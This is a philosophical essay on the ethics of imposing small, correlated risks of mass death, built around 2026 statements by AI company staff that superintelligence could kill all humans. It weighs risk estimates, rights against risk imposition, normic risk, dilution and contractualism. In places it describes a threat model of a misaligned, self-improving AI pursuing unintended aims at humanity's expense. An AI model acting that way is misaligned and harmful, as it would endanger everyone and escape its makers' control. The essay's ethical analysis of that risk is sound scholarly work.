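# The Ethics of Imposing Small Probabilities of Mass Death on People Who Have Not Consented

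## What it means to impose a small risk of mass death

The ethics of risk is the part of moral philosophy that deals with acts that might harm someone. Driving is the usual example, because most trips hurt nobody but a few kill, and the driver cannot know in advance which ones will. A much harder case is an activity that might cause mass death, meaning the death of a large share or all of humanity, when the people at risk have not consented. Some employees of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, now say publicly that their industry is engaged in such an activity.

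### What the employees said

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from very large amounts of data, first at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and then for four months at Anthropic. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reproduces his resignation thread, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people in every kind of ability.) He added that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that senior figures voice this fear more freely in private than to the press.

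Coxon was reporting other people's beliefs, and he gave no probability. He did not accuse Anthropic of a particular lapse, and he said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race will eventually have to cut corners. He also said that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which weakens the suggestion that he was talking up their value, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

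The number came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. He replied that Coxon was correct, that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that he personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. In a follow-up, he said he thinks the risk from present models is low. He worries instead about recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one.

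When CNN asked Anthropic for comment, the company pointed to that follow-up, according to Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman in *'Gambling with our lives'*. Their report mistakenly gives Hubinger's estimate as "under 10%". Most importantly, the figure is one person's estimate and not a company forecast, as The Next Web points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

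A third member of staff, Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps within a few years. He added that "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Marks was speaking in a personal capacity (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, 2026). He said companies build the technology anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. It is unclear how many of their colleagues agree. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks the fear of extinction is misplaced but accepts that a substantial group of employees at these companies share it, though perhaps not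 a majority.

### How far the estimates spread

Others in the field have given figures both higher and lower than Hubinger's, often for different events. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2025 that there was "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly", in a clip reproduced by Windows Central, but that could happen without mass death. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, without naming a period. It also reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the chance at 70% within three years if governments do not regulate and companies do not agree to slow down. Someone who accepted Williams's figure but saw a 50% chance of regulation or a slowdown would put the total risk at only 35%, plus whatever was added by the risk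 that remained even with regulation or a slowdown.

Surveys give lower figures. In 2023 researchers asked people who work on AI how likely future advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. The answers ranged from 0% to 100%, as Kauk notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). Kauk put the same question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with far less spread. The models' agreement probably adds little evidence, since they learned from much the same human writing.

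"Disempowerment" could leave everybody alive, so the survey does not quite measure the danger at issue here. A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute comes closer. Between May and June 2026 it asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median answers for two scenarios:

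| If AI progress to 2030 is | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Hubinger's estimate is more than 10% by about 2036. Even in the rapid scenario, the median expert's estimate is 5% by 2050, and that is for a far less severe event. Hubinger's estimate is high among experts in general, but not among the insiders quoted above.

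At the other end, some researchers put the chance of extinction at effectively zero. The word "small" therefore covers anything from one in a million, or less, to more than one in ten, and the moral arguments change across that range. With roughly eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, while a one-in-ten chance amounts to 800 million. Near the bottom of the range, each person faces little danger, and the question is whether imposing it on so many people can add up to a serious wrong. Near the top, the danger to any one person is enough to give that person ample reason to object. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares the situation to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

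### Those who reject the numbers

Several critics think the whole exercise is a mistake. One of them, the science writer Philip Ball, thinks the proper reply to Coxon and Hubinger is to challenge the framing rather than the probabilities. His article *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026) argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate by drawing on old stories about intelligent machines and presenting its own progress as close to a law of nature, and that journalists then assumed the people who make the technology must know best. Ball has a point about expertise. Being good at training models doesn't make someone good at forecasting what they will do to the world, and nobody has a record of getting forecasts of this kind right. But an unreliable forecaster may still be describing a real hazard, so the objection is a reason to look for better evidence.

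*Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) argues that talk of extinction is convenient for tech executives, whether or not they believe it, because it draws attention away from existing harms, including those from data centres and AI weapons. This could be entirely true and the danger of mass death could also be real, in which case a company may have to answer for both the existing harms and the risk it imposes.

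Lambert objects more directly. He calls estimating annihilation "useless" and the chance of complete extinction "so low it isn't worth discussing", because he expects human bottlenecks and the models' uneven abilities to make self-improvement too "lossy" for the runaway loop Hubinger fears to get going. He does think AI-caused disasters are worth debating, and names attacks on critical infrastructure and biological risks. Some of those could kill a great many people, so part of the moral problem remains even on his view.

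The writer Cal Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* treats Hubinger's reply as a threat, which is worse than a bad forecast. That is polemical, since Hubinger was warning people and plainly did not want the outcome. Still, a developer who estimates the chance that its own kind of product will kill everyone differs from an astronomer who estimates the chance of an asteroid strike, because the astronomer plays no part in causing the danger.

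### Imposing a risk

The developer is doing what philosophers call risk imposition, which means raising the probability that someone else will be harmed, whether or not the harm occurs. A driver who speeds past a school and hits nobody has still imposed a risk on the children.

The word "raises" implies a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which makes each AI developer's contribution to the risk harder to estimate than the total risk. Hubinger was estimating the chance that AI kills everyone, whoever builds it, not how much Anthropic adds to that chance. Coxon described colleagues at Anthropic as believing that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first despite the risk. If they are right, the company's work might even lower the total risk. A driver could make a similar argument for entering an illegal street race, on the grounds that it will go ahead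 anyway and he is the most careful entrant. But he also adds a car to the road and gives the other drivers another rival to beat.

Per-person risk is the probability that an activity will kill a given individual. In a town of 100,000 where cars kill ten people a year, it averages one in 10,000 a year. When the feared event would kill everybody, the per-person risk equals the probability of the event. On Hubinger's estimate, each person now alive therefore faces a chance of more than 10% over the decade, or a little over 1% a year if the danger is spread evenly (leaving aside those who die of something else first). The forecasting panel's definition of catastrophe requires the death of at least a tenth of humanity, so a 1% chance of that event by 2030 means an average per-person risk between one in 1,000 and one in 100, depending on how many would die.

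Two activities can carry the same per-person risk and still differ greatly. Imagine a country of 300 million people where road crashes kill about 30,000 every year. Crashes are mostly separate events, so the toll hardly varies. Now imagine a second country of the same size, with no road deaths but with a machine that has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of killing everyone. In both countries, each resident's annual risk is one in 10,000 and the expected annual toll is 30,000. But the second country has an even chance of going almost 7,000 years without a single death, and when the deaths come, nobody is left to learn from them. The machine and the feared AI catastrophe are both examples of correlated risks, which strike many people together or not at all.

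An act can be permissible given what the agent had reason to believe but impermissible given how things really were. For example, a motorist has her car serviced and drives carefully, but her brakes fail without warning and she kills a cyclist. Philosophers say that her drive was permissible in the evidence-relative sense and impermissible in the fact-relative sense. The reverse is true of a drunk driver who gets home without meeting another car. Similarly, if someone launches a superintelligence and it turns out harmless, the launch will have been permissible in the fact-relative sense, but it may still have been wrong on the evidence. Since nobody can know the outcome before acting, only the evidence-relative sense can guide a decision.

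Evidence here means what a person has reason to believe, which may differ from what she does believe. A drunk driver is not excused by feeling sure of his driving, nor is an executive excused by dismissing good evidence of danger. Similarly, Hubinger's sincerity does not show that the evidence supports 10%. But sincere belief still has some moral weight. Suppose a man thinks there is a one in ten chance that a gun is loaded, points it at a stranger and pulls the trigger. He has done something ugly even if he had every reason to know that the gun was empty. If the sceptics are right about AI, the danger does not exist, but people who believed in it and carried on for profit are not wholly excused.

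### What kind of probability this is

We can measure the risk of dying on the road by dividing the number of road deaths by the population. Nobody can do this for extinction by AI. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains, estimates of that risk rest on theoretical argument and expert judgement about situations that have never occurred, and they follow no standard method. They are subjective probabilities, or degrees of belief. Comparing such a number with a lottery gives it a fairly exact meaning. Someone who gives an event a 10% probability thinks it is exactly as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn that holds ten red balls and ninety white ones. Hubinger thinks the death of all humans within a decade is more likely than drawing a red ball from that urn.

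Over many forecasts, we can check how carefully someone holds such beliefs, because about one in ten of the events to which a good forecaster gives 10% will happen. Forecasts of extinction can't be checked this way. The figures are also rough. *The Problem* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on AI, as calling a 10% chance within 20 years reasonable, and as saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was above 50%. When organisers of a public event at Harvard put a somewhat reworded version of the researchers' survey question to their self-selected audience, the mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' own. Axios observed that inside an AI company, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

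A danger can matter before anyone can measure it. A demolition foreman who thinks there may be a one-in-ten chance that somebody is still in the building has no frequency to go on either, because this building has never come down before. He must not press the button, and his uncertainty is itself a reason to send someone in to look. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* similarly argues that precautions are warranted if there is even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity could not be confident of surviving. It challenges anyone who disagrees to say which premise is false. This is useful because it separates people like Lambert, who dispute the facts, from people who might accept the 1% but deny that such an uncertain figure should govern policy.

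Because the estimates are soft, an argument that works if the chance is 10% but fails if it is 2% is weak. An argument that needs only a chance well above negligible is much stronger, though Lambert would reject even that. Outsiders also cannot check an insider's estimate. The people who bear the risk have a grievance, since they must take the developers' word for its size, and anyone who would do something drastic because of such an estimate could not show other people that it was right.

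Imposing such a risk raises three questions. The first is what developers owe the people they expose, which depends partly on whether putting someone at risk is wrong even if no harm results. The second is whether consent or compensation could make the risk permissible, given that billions of people are exposed and the worst outcome would leave nobody alive to compensate. The third is whether anyone may use defensive force against those who create the danger. The ordinary conditions for self-defence weigh heavily against private violence when a threat is remote, uncertain and created by many people.

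## Whether people have a right not to be put at risk

Suppose a man puts one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at his sleeping housemate's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty. He never does it again, and she never finds out. In "Imposing Risks", the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson called such acts pure risk impositions, because the harm they risk never occurs.

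Almost everyone agrees that the man did something seriously wrong. It is harder to explain how he wronged her, since she woke up as healthy as ever. Martin Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition* (2024), lists several signs that he infringed one of her rights. No amount of fun could justify what he did, a bystander could have used force to stop him, and the state could punish him for it. (Defensive force has further conditions, such as imminence, which a gun at someone's head meets and most risks do not.)

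It matters whether putting someone at risk violates their rights or is merely wrong. The Stockholm University research proposal *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights* points out that claims to compensation and to self-defence both rest on a prior right, and that we can know whether an act was permissible without knowing whether anyone had a right against it. If people have a right not to be put at risk, a company that creates a real chance of mass death may infringe the rights of everyone alive, even if the disaster never happens.

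### The problem of paralysis

The obvious proposal is that we all have a right that others not expose us to any risk of harm. It leads to what philosophers call the problem of paralysis:

1. Everyone has a right that others not expose them to any risk of harm.
2. Almost every ordinary act exposes somebody to some risk of harm.
3. It is always wrong to infringe a right.
4. Therefore almost every ordinary act is wrong.

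Smith gives the example of making toast, which has a chance of perhaps one in billions per slice of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. It would be absurd to conclude that neighbours have a right that others not make toast, so at least one premise must be false, and the second seems true.

Robert Nozick was the first to raise the difficulty, in 1974. He could hardly avoid it, because he held both that rights are absolute and that a right against a risk is as strong as the right against the harm itself. Thomson rejected the idea that rights are absolute. She thought that limiting the right to larger risks would require a threshold, that the threshold would be vague, and that rights would multiply out of control. Dennis McKerlie was more pessimistic, concluding in "Rights and Risk" (1986) that "the rights view cannot handle risk in a satisfactory way".

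Giving up the right against risk may not be enough to escape paralysis. In *The paralysis argument* (2021), Mogensen and MacAskill argue that because everyday acts have major long-term consequences that nobody can foresee, the common view that doing harm is especially hard to justify implies that we should try to do as little as possible. They think the best response is to accept a very demanding duty to do good, focused on the distant future. They do not rely on a right against risk, so the problem may lie partly in how we think about harm in general.

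If we knew what makes the gunman's act wrong, we might also see why making toast is innocent.

### Whether risk is itself a harm

Perhaps the sleeper was harmed. In *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003), Claire Finkelstein argues that being at risk in itself makes people worse off. People want not to be at risk, and the gunman frustrates that desire even if his victim never learns of the danger. Finkelstein calls this a risk harm and distinguishes it from an outcome harm, such as a bullet wound. If she is right, moral theory becomes simpler, because harm already helps to settle what the law may forbid, how strong a right is and how much force a defender may use. A developer who raised everyone's chance of dying would also have already harmed eight billion people, even if its systems never injured anyone.

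Joseph Bowen's *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'* (2022) gives two good reasons for doubt, the first of which concerns desires. If a man wants it to snow in the mountains only so that he can ski, and it snows but he doesn't go, the snow has done him no good. Similarly, most people want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid harm, so a risk that leads to no harm has not deprived them of anything they wanted for its own sake.

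Bowen's other reason is arithmetical. Suppose one person faces a 50% chance of an electric shock, another faces a 25% chance of the same shock, and both are shocked. Put the harm of the shock at 100. If risk is a further harm in proportion to its probability, the first person has suffered 150 and the second 125, which is hard to believe when they had the same shock. Finkelstein replies that the outcome harm absorbs the risk harm, so that both end up at 100. But the first person had already suffered a harm of 50 before the shock, and the second only 25, so the shock itself must have added 50 for the first person and 75 for the second, which is just as odd. We can still say that whoever imposed the risks wronged the first person more, but we cannot explain the greater wrong as a greater harm.

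Stephen Perry argues from the nature of probability that a risk is not a harm unless it materialises. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights* (2012), explains the argument with a workplace toxin that gives a severe respiratory disease to about a quarter of the men who breathe it. Only men with certain traits are susceptible, and a doctor who knew enough could identify them. The 25% figure describes the group, and we apply it to each man only because we don't know whether he has those traits. On Perry's view, the exposure harms a man only if it makes him ill.

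Perry still believes that imposing a risk can infringe a right, because people's basic interest in not being harmed is so weighty that they also have an interest in its being secure. In Steigleder's version, each person has a right that others not expose them to risks of serious harm without sufficient reason. One objection is that if risk only reflects our ignorance, it is unclear why that ignorance should give the sleeper a complaint. The best reply is that the man wronged her in the evidence-relative sense. Her complaint is about what he did given what he knew, and nothing he knew ruled out her death. The same reply works for AI. Undiscovered facts may already settle whether a particular design would kill everyone, but a developer who launches it without finding out is testing it at the risk of everyone's lives.

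### Lost options and arbitrary power

John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk on people can wrong them by narrowing the range of safe options they need in order to be autonomous. He compares it to hiding traps in a field, which takes away the option of walking there safely, even from people who never learn of the traps and never step on one. With enough traps, nobody could lead a life of their own choosing.

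This appeal to autonomy explains how a risk can matter when nobody is hurt or frightened. Bowen objects that it leaves out too many victims. A baby and someone in the last stages of Alzheimer's disease have no autonomy to lose, yet playing Russian roulette on either of them is plainly wrong. It is also unclear which option the gunman takes from a sleeping woman. Killing her would have taken away all her future choices, but he only risked killing her.

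The trap analogy also fits a global danger badly. Someone who hears about the traps can walk somewhere else, but people face a risk of human extinction wherever they go. Oberdiek could answer that such a risk removes the most important option, living out one's life without it. I think that is true, but then the complaint about lost options adds little to the plain complaint that somebody might get killed.

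*Dominating Risk Impositions* (2022), by Maheshwari and Nyholm, begins with a dispute in Chandler, Arizona, where residents objected in 2018 to trials of self-driving cars on their streets. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. His father said "I do not want to be their real-world mistake", and his mother complained that nobody had asked them. Some residents slashed tyres, threw rocks and waved guns. Maheshwari and Nyholm think the parents had identified a distinct wrong, which political philosophers call domination.

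To be dominated is to be subject to another person's will. The standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. The slave is still unfree, because the master could change his mind and nobody would stop him. On Maheshwari and Nyholm's account, imposing a risk is dominating when one party has arbitrary power over the safety of another, who depends on that party and cannot easily get away. Power is arbitrary when its holder can use it at will and with impunity, beyond the control of the people subject to it. Companies moved their self-driving car tests to Arizona partly because its rules were laxer than California's, and no procedure required anyone to consult the residents.

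The account fits AI development better than it fits the cars. A family could leave Chandler, with some difficulty, but no one can move away from a danger to the whole species. The account also explains why people might resent the risk even if it turns out smaller than they feared, and why money would not satisfy them. They would still lack a say in the decision and a check on those who make it.

The account seems to condemn too much. Someone who throws a frisbee in a park exposes strangers to a slight risk at his own discretion. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that this does involve some domination, but that the benefits of letting people play outweigh it. They also accept that something else must explain why it is wrong to endanger babies and animals. These replies are reasonable, but they leave the acceptability of a risk depending mostly on its size. A company with unchecked power to impose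 a one-in-a-billion risk also dominates people, and a 10% risk of extinction would be far too high even if an elected parliament approved it under every proper check.

### Drawing a line or weighing every risk

Some philosophers amend the first premise of the paralysis argument so that people have a right only against risks above some threshold, a view called the High Risk Thesis. It fits common sense, since it permits making toast but not playing Russian roulette, where the chance of death is one in six. Its supporters can add exceptions for people who consent, for disasters that only a risky act can prevent, and for risks that people impose on one another to everyone's benefit. AI developers who say they must build the technology before someone worse does are in effect appealing to the second exception.

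Thomson's worry about vagueness isn't fatal, because many useful lines are vague. Smith raises a harder problem. Suppose people have a right only against risks above one in 500,000. The gunman now takes 100,000 revolvers, puts a single bullet in one of them, picks a gun at random and fires at the sleeper. Her risk is one in 600,000, so he has not infringed the right. Yet his enjoyment still doesn't justify what he did, and a bystander may still stop him. With enough revolvers, the risk could fall below that of making toast, but firing at her would still be morally very different.

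David McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997), accepts the first premise and rejects the third. He holds that every risk, however slight, infringes a right, but that the strength of the right depends on how bad the harm would be, discounted by how unlikely it is. Michael Zimmerman defends a similar view. An infringement is permissible when the reasons for it sufficiently outweigh the burden on the person whose right it is. Ordinary life can therefore carry on, because the rights it infringes are so weak. We already accept permissible infringements in other cases. If I will die without some medicine from your large stock, and there is no time to ask, I may take it even though doing so infringes your right to it.

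McCarthy's view needs no threshold, and it gives a sensible answer when the risk is high. A 10% chance of death would infringe a right about a tenth as strong as the right not to be killed, which is still very strong. The view is harder to accept when the risk is tiny. If making toast infringes the neighbours' rights, then wanting toast must be enough to outweigh a right, and a right so easily outweighed doesn't seem worth having. Critics call this the cheapening of rights. If every infringement also called for some compensation, we would constantly owe a little to everyone near us, and keeping track of these debts would paralyse us again.

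McCarthy must also explain why firing one of the 100,000 revolvers is so much worse than making toast, when both infringe a right and both carry a tiny risk. Following a suggestion of Thomson's, he says that the gunman intends to impose the risk, whereas the cook only foresees it. Smith offers a counterexample. A man's toaster is broken, and someone offers to make him toast if he will play the low-risk version of roulette on his neighbour. If he accepts, he is hardly better than someone who plays for the thrill, even though he only wants toast and has no wish to endanger anybody. In the reverse case, a spiteful man who doesn't want toast runs his toaster purely to impose a minute risk on his neighbour. The neighbour still couldn't justifiably break his fingers, or even smash the toaster, to stop him.

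### Normal and abnormal harms

Smith concludes that philosophers should have been revising their assumption that the size of a risk is simply its probability, rather than their theories of rights. He thinks an equally legitimate measure is what he calls normic risk, which depends on how much special explanation a harm would need if it happened.

If the man with 100,000 revolvers kills the sleeper, her death needs no further explanation, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and it was in the one he fired. Her death would be very improbable but normal in Smith's sense, just as any particular set of winning lottery numbers is improbable but needs no explanation. If a neighbour dies because somebody made toast, we would need to ask whether the wiring was faulty, whether something flammable was beside the toaster, and why nobody put the fire out or raised the alarm.

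Smith makes this more exact by ranking possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things might go. The most normal worlds have rank 0, the next most normal have rank 1, and so on. To find how abnormal a harm would be, given an act, take the most normal worlds in which the act causes the harm and the most normal worlds in which the act takes place, and subtract the second rank from the first:

abnormality of the harm = rank(act causes harm) − rank(act)

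In the roulette case, the abnormality of her dying is 0 however many revolvers there are, because she dies in some of the most normal worlds in which the man fires. In the toast case, it is high. Lower abnormality means higher normic risk, so roulette always carries the greatest possible normic risk. Smith proposes the Normic High Risk Thesis, which holds that people have a right that others not act in ways that make the abnormality of their being harmed fall below some threshold. On this thesis, roulette infringes the right but making toast does not.

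Smith speculates that abnormality matters because it bears on responsibility. If making toast leads to a death, the fault lies partly with a gas leak or bad wiring that the cook neither knew about nor controlled. If low-risk roulette leads to a death, the gunman is fully responsible, since nothing else intervened. This is plausible, but it makes the theory depend on how we describe the act. "He used his toaster" and "he used his toaster, which had been sparking all week" can describe the same act, yet a fire is much less abnormal on the second description. Smith admits that a complete theory would need a principled way of choosing between descriptions.

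### Whether an AI catastrophe would be abnormal

Suppose that AI kills a large part of humanity, after people who built it had said in public that it might. The catastrophe could still be abnormal even though they forecast it. A fire brigade can predict that toasters will start some fires next year, and each of those fires will still need an explanation. Whether a predicted harm is abnormal depends on why the forecasters expect it.

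Some of them have said why. Evan Hubinger, for instance, admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. If a company launched one without such a plan, and it pursued aims its makers had not intended at our expense, we would be horrified, but we would hardly need to look for a hidden fault, because nobody had known how to give the system the right aims. The case resembles the revolver, where nothing keeps the bullet out of the fatal chamber. The developer also could not plead ignorance of the cause, as the cook can with a gas leak, because it had announced the cause beforehand.

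For one of today's models to kill billions of people, by contrast, several things would probably have to go wrong together, perhaps including a malicious user, failed safeguards and a slow response from governments. Each would need explaining, so the harm would be more abnormal on Smith's account. Sceptics such as Nathan Lambert would say the same of AI catastrophe in general. Much of the factual disagreement about AI would then also be a disagreement about which outcomes are normal.

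Normic risk also depends on which act we assess. Training one more model might carry little of it, while racing to build a superintelligence with no method for controlling it carries a great deal, even though the race consists of training one model after another. A company would prefer the first description. I think the second is fairer for a company openly aiming at superintelligence, just as we judge a drunk man's drive home as a whole and not yard by yard.

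Those questions matter less when the probability of harm is high. Smith points out that someone could accept both theses and hold that an act infringes people's rights if it carries either a high probability of harm or a high normic risk. A 10% chance of death, as in Russian roulette with a ten-chamber revolver, would exceed any sensible threshold even if the death would need a great deal of explaining. When the probability is tiny, normalcy decides whether the act infringes rights. If a company set up a mechanism with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone and nothing to stop the unlucky outcome, it would infringe everybody's rights on Smith's account, but not under a probability threshold alone.

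### Spreading the risk thinly

A threshold of probability has another weakness. McCarthy, adapting a case of McKerlie's, imagines a man who wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he tips it into the pond he shares with his neighbour, she faces a one-in-1,000 risk of harm. If he tips it into the river, each of the million people downstream faces a risk of one in a million. Put the threshold anywhere between those figures, and the pond infringes a right while the river infringes none. Yet if the risks are independent, the chance that the river harms at least one person is

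1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

A theory meant to protect people requires the man to choose the option that will probably hurt somebody (Smith gives 64%). This is the dilution problem, and it is far worse when a risk can be spread over the whole world. If the threshold is one in 500,000, someone could expose eight billion people to independent risks just below it, expect to kill almost 16,000 of them, and infringe no one's rights. Contractualism, which compares objections person by person, has a similar difficulty.

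McKerlie thought that only a right held by the group could solve this problem, which would be a strange addition to a theory about individuals. McCarthy's view handles the case easily, because tipping the chemical into the river infringes a million rights, while tipping it into the pond infringes only one. Smith's view handles it if the river is like roulette, with doses that vary and are sometimes harmful in the normal course of events. But if high fences keep people away from the water, anyone harmed would have had to climb over, and that would need explaining. In that case, Smith allows that the river may be the better choice, even though the chance of harming someone is still over 60%. He concedes that some readers will find this hard to accept, as I do.

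The man can reduce each person's risk by spreading it over more people downstream, but only because the risks in the river are separate. A correlated risk can't be diluted this way. A 1% chance of human extinction exposes each person to a 1% chance of death, whether the world holds eight people or eight billion. That is 5,000 times a threshold of one in 500,000, and ten times the neighbour's risk at the pond. Any threshold low enough to protect the neighbour therefore also protects everyone on Earth from a 1% chance of extinction. Even if the catastrophe would kill only one person in ten, and no one could know which, a 1% chance of it would put each person at the same risk as the neighbour.

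A developer might also try to divide the risk among contributors or over time. If its work adds only a hundredth of a 10% danger, with competitors and governments responsible for the rest, it still exposes each person to a risk of one in 1,000. Similarly, ten thousand steps that each carry a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone add up to a risk of about 1%, though no single step comes near the threshold. To rule out this division over time, the threshold has to apply to the whole course of conduct, which is how we would judge someone who poisoned a well by adding drops that were each harmless.

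A one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone may be too small to infringe anyone's rights. Each person's risk is about as small as the risk from a neighbour's toaster, and the expected number of deaths is eight. Supporters of a probability threshold would say that the risk infringes no one's rights. McCarthy would say that it infringes everyone's, but so weakly that a serious benefit such as a new vaccine could probably outweigh all eight billion infringements. Smith's answer would depend on whether the disaster would need explaining. I doubt most people would feel wronged if there were a good reason for the risk, though they might if someone imposed it for amusement.

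The threshold of one in 500,000 is much harder to accept when the risk is one in a million. Many people would take a risk of that size without hesitation, but the expected deaths now run into the thousands. Because the risk is only half the threshold, defenders of the threshold have to say that nobody has a right not to be exposed to it. Smith advises those who can't accept such verdicts to allow that something other than individual rights can determine whether an act is wrong.

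## How one person's small risk is weighed when everyone shares it

Rights protect people one at a time. To judge a danger that billions of people share, we also need to know how one person's small risk combines with everyone else's. Imagine an activity that gives each of the world's 8.2 billion people, on average, a 1% risk of death. It could do so in three ways:

- (A) Named victims: 82 million people will die, we know who they are, and everyone else is safe.
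- (B) Separate risks: each person independently faces a 1% risk, so about 82 million people will almost certainly die, but nobody knows which.
- (C) Shared fate: there is a 1% chance that everyone dies and a 99% chance that nobody does.

The expected number of deaths is 82 million in each case, roughly the population of Germany. When everyone shares the same fate, the risk is correlated, as with the danger of human extinction from AI.

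### Counting expected deaths

Expected-value reasoning multiplies the badness of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. If every death is equally bad and nothing else matters, the three cases are equally bad, and a benefit that justified one would justify the others.

Many people find this view too simple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) describes two common preferences that the view rules out. Some people especially want to avoid large disasters, so they would rather accept a one-in-1,000 chance that one person dies than a one-in-100,000 chance that fifty people die. Others want to avoid putting any individual in great danger, so they would rather expose a hundred people to a 1% risk of death than one person to a 90% risk. Of the three cases, people with the first preference will think the shared fate is worst, and people with the second will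 think the case of the named victims is worst.

Both preferences lead to more deaths on average. The first results in 0.001 expected deaths instead of 0.0005, and the second in 1 instead of 0.9. A defender of expected value can fairly ask what makes the extra deaths worthwhile. The usual answer is that we owe each person a justification, and the victims may not have to accept "fewer people died on average" as one.

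### Judging by how people end up

According to contractualism, as T. M. Scanlon sets it out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A "complaint" is a person's objection to a principle because of what it would do to them. Contractualists compare complaints person by person and never add them up, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death.

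This is clear enough when we know what will happen to everybody. When we don't, contractualists must choose between judging people's complaints ex ante, by their prospects before the outcome is known, and ex post, by how they eventually fare.

Scanlon at first took the ex post view. He thought that a low probability of harm does not weaken the victim's complaint, and that probability matters only because it affects how much care we must take. Sophia Reibetanz argued in the same year that if we know a principle will lead to someone's death, that person has a complaint based on the full harm of dying, even if we can't yet say who it is. On this view, killing named victims and imposing separate risks are equally hard to justify, because about 82 million people will die in both cases.

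The ex post view has more trouble with a risk under which everyone lives or dies together. Reibetanz's argument depends on knowing that someone will die, and here probably nobody will. If an ex post contractualist discounts the complaint for the 99% chance that nobody dies, it becomes a hundred times weaker than the complaint against separate risks. Risking everyone's death at once would then be much easier to justify than an activity with the same expected death toll that leaves 99% of people alive. If she doesn't discount it, even a one-in-a-billion chance of death counts as much as certain death, and the problem of paralysis returns.

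The ex post view also seems to forbid ordinary activities. Delivery vans in a large country are certain to kill some pedestrians every year. Each victim has a far stronger complaint than anyone who would have had to collect a parcel, so the view seems to require a ban on deliveries. Barbara Fried, in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that this difficulty is general. She thinks many of the principles that contractualists propose are aggregation, the adding up of harms and benefits across people, under another name. The rest, she argues, work only in a few odd cases and would forbid all action if we applied them to the everyday conduct that causes most accidental harm.

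### Judging by people's prospects

Aaron James and others think contractualists can avoid this problem by taking the ex ante view, which Scanlon later favoured. It discounts each person's complaint by the probability that she will suffer the harm. Before the year begins, a pedestrian has a tiny chance of being hit by a van and a large chance of enjoying a year of deliveries, so she has little to complain about.

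*Contractualism and Social Risk* (Frick 2015) gives the best-known argument for this view. In its example, a virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them, and we can produce only one vaccine. Vaccine 1 is certain to save every child but leaves each with a limp. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 0.1% chance of dying and otherwise leaves them unharmed, so about 1,000 children will die. Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children but is useless for the other 1,000, whom we can already identify by their genes.

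Most people think we may choose Vaccine 2 over Vaccine 1, since a loving parent might well accept a one-in-1,000 risk of death to spare a child a lifelong limp. It seems wrong to choose Vaccine 3 over Vaccine 1, because we would have to tell 1,000 particular children that they must die so that others can walk normally. The ex post view can't easily explain this difference, because about 1,000 children die with Vaccine 2 or Vaccine 3. The ex ante view can, because Vaccine 2 is a good gamble for every child.

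On the ex ante view, the case with named victims is the most objectionable of our examples, because each victim faces certain death. The separate risks and the shared fate are equally objectionable, because each person's complaint in both cases is a 1% chance of dying, and it gets no stronger when billions of others have the same one.

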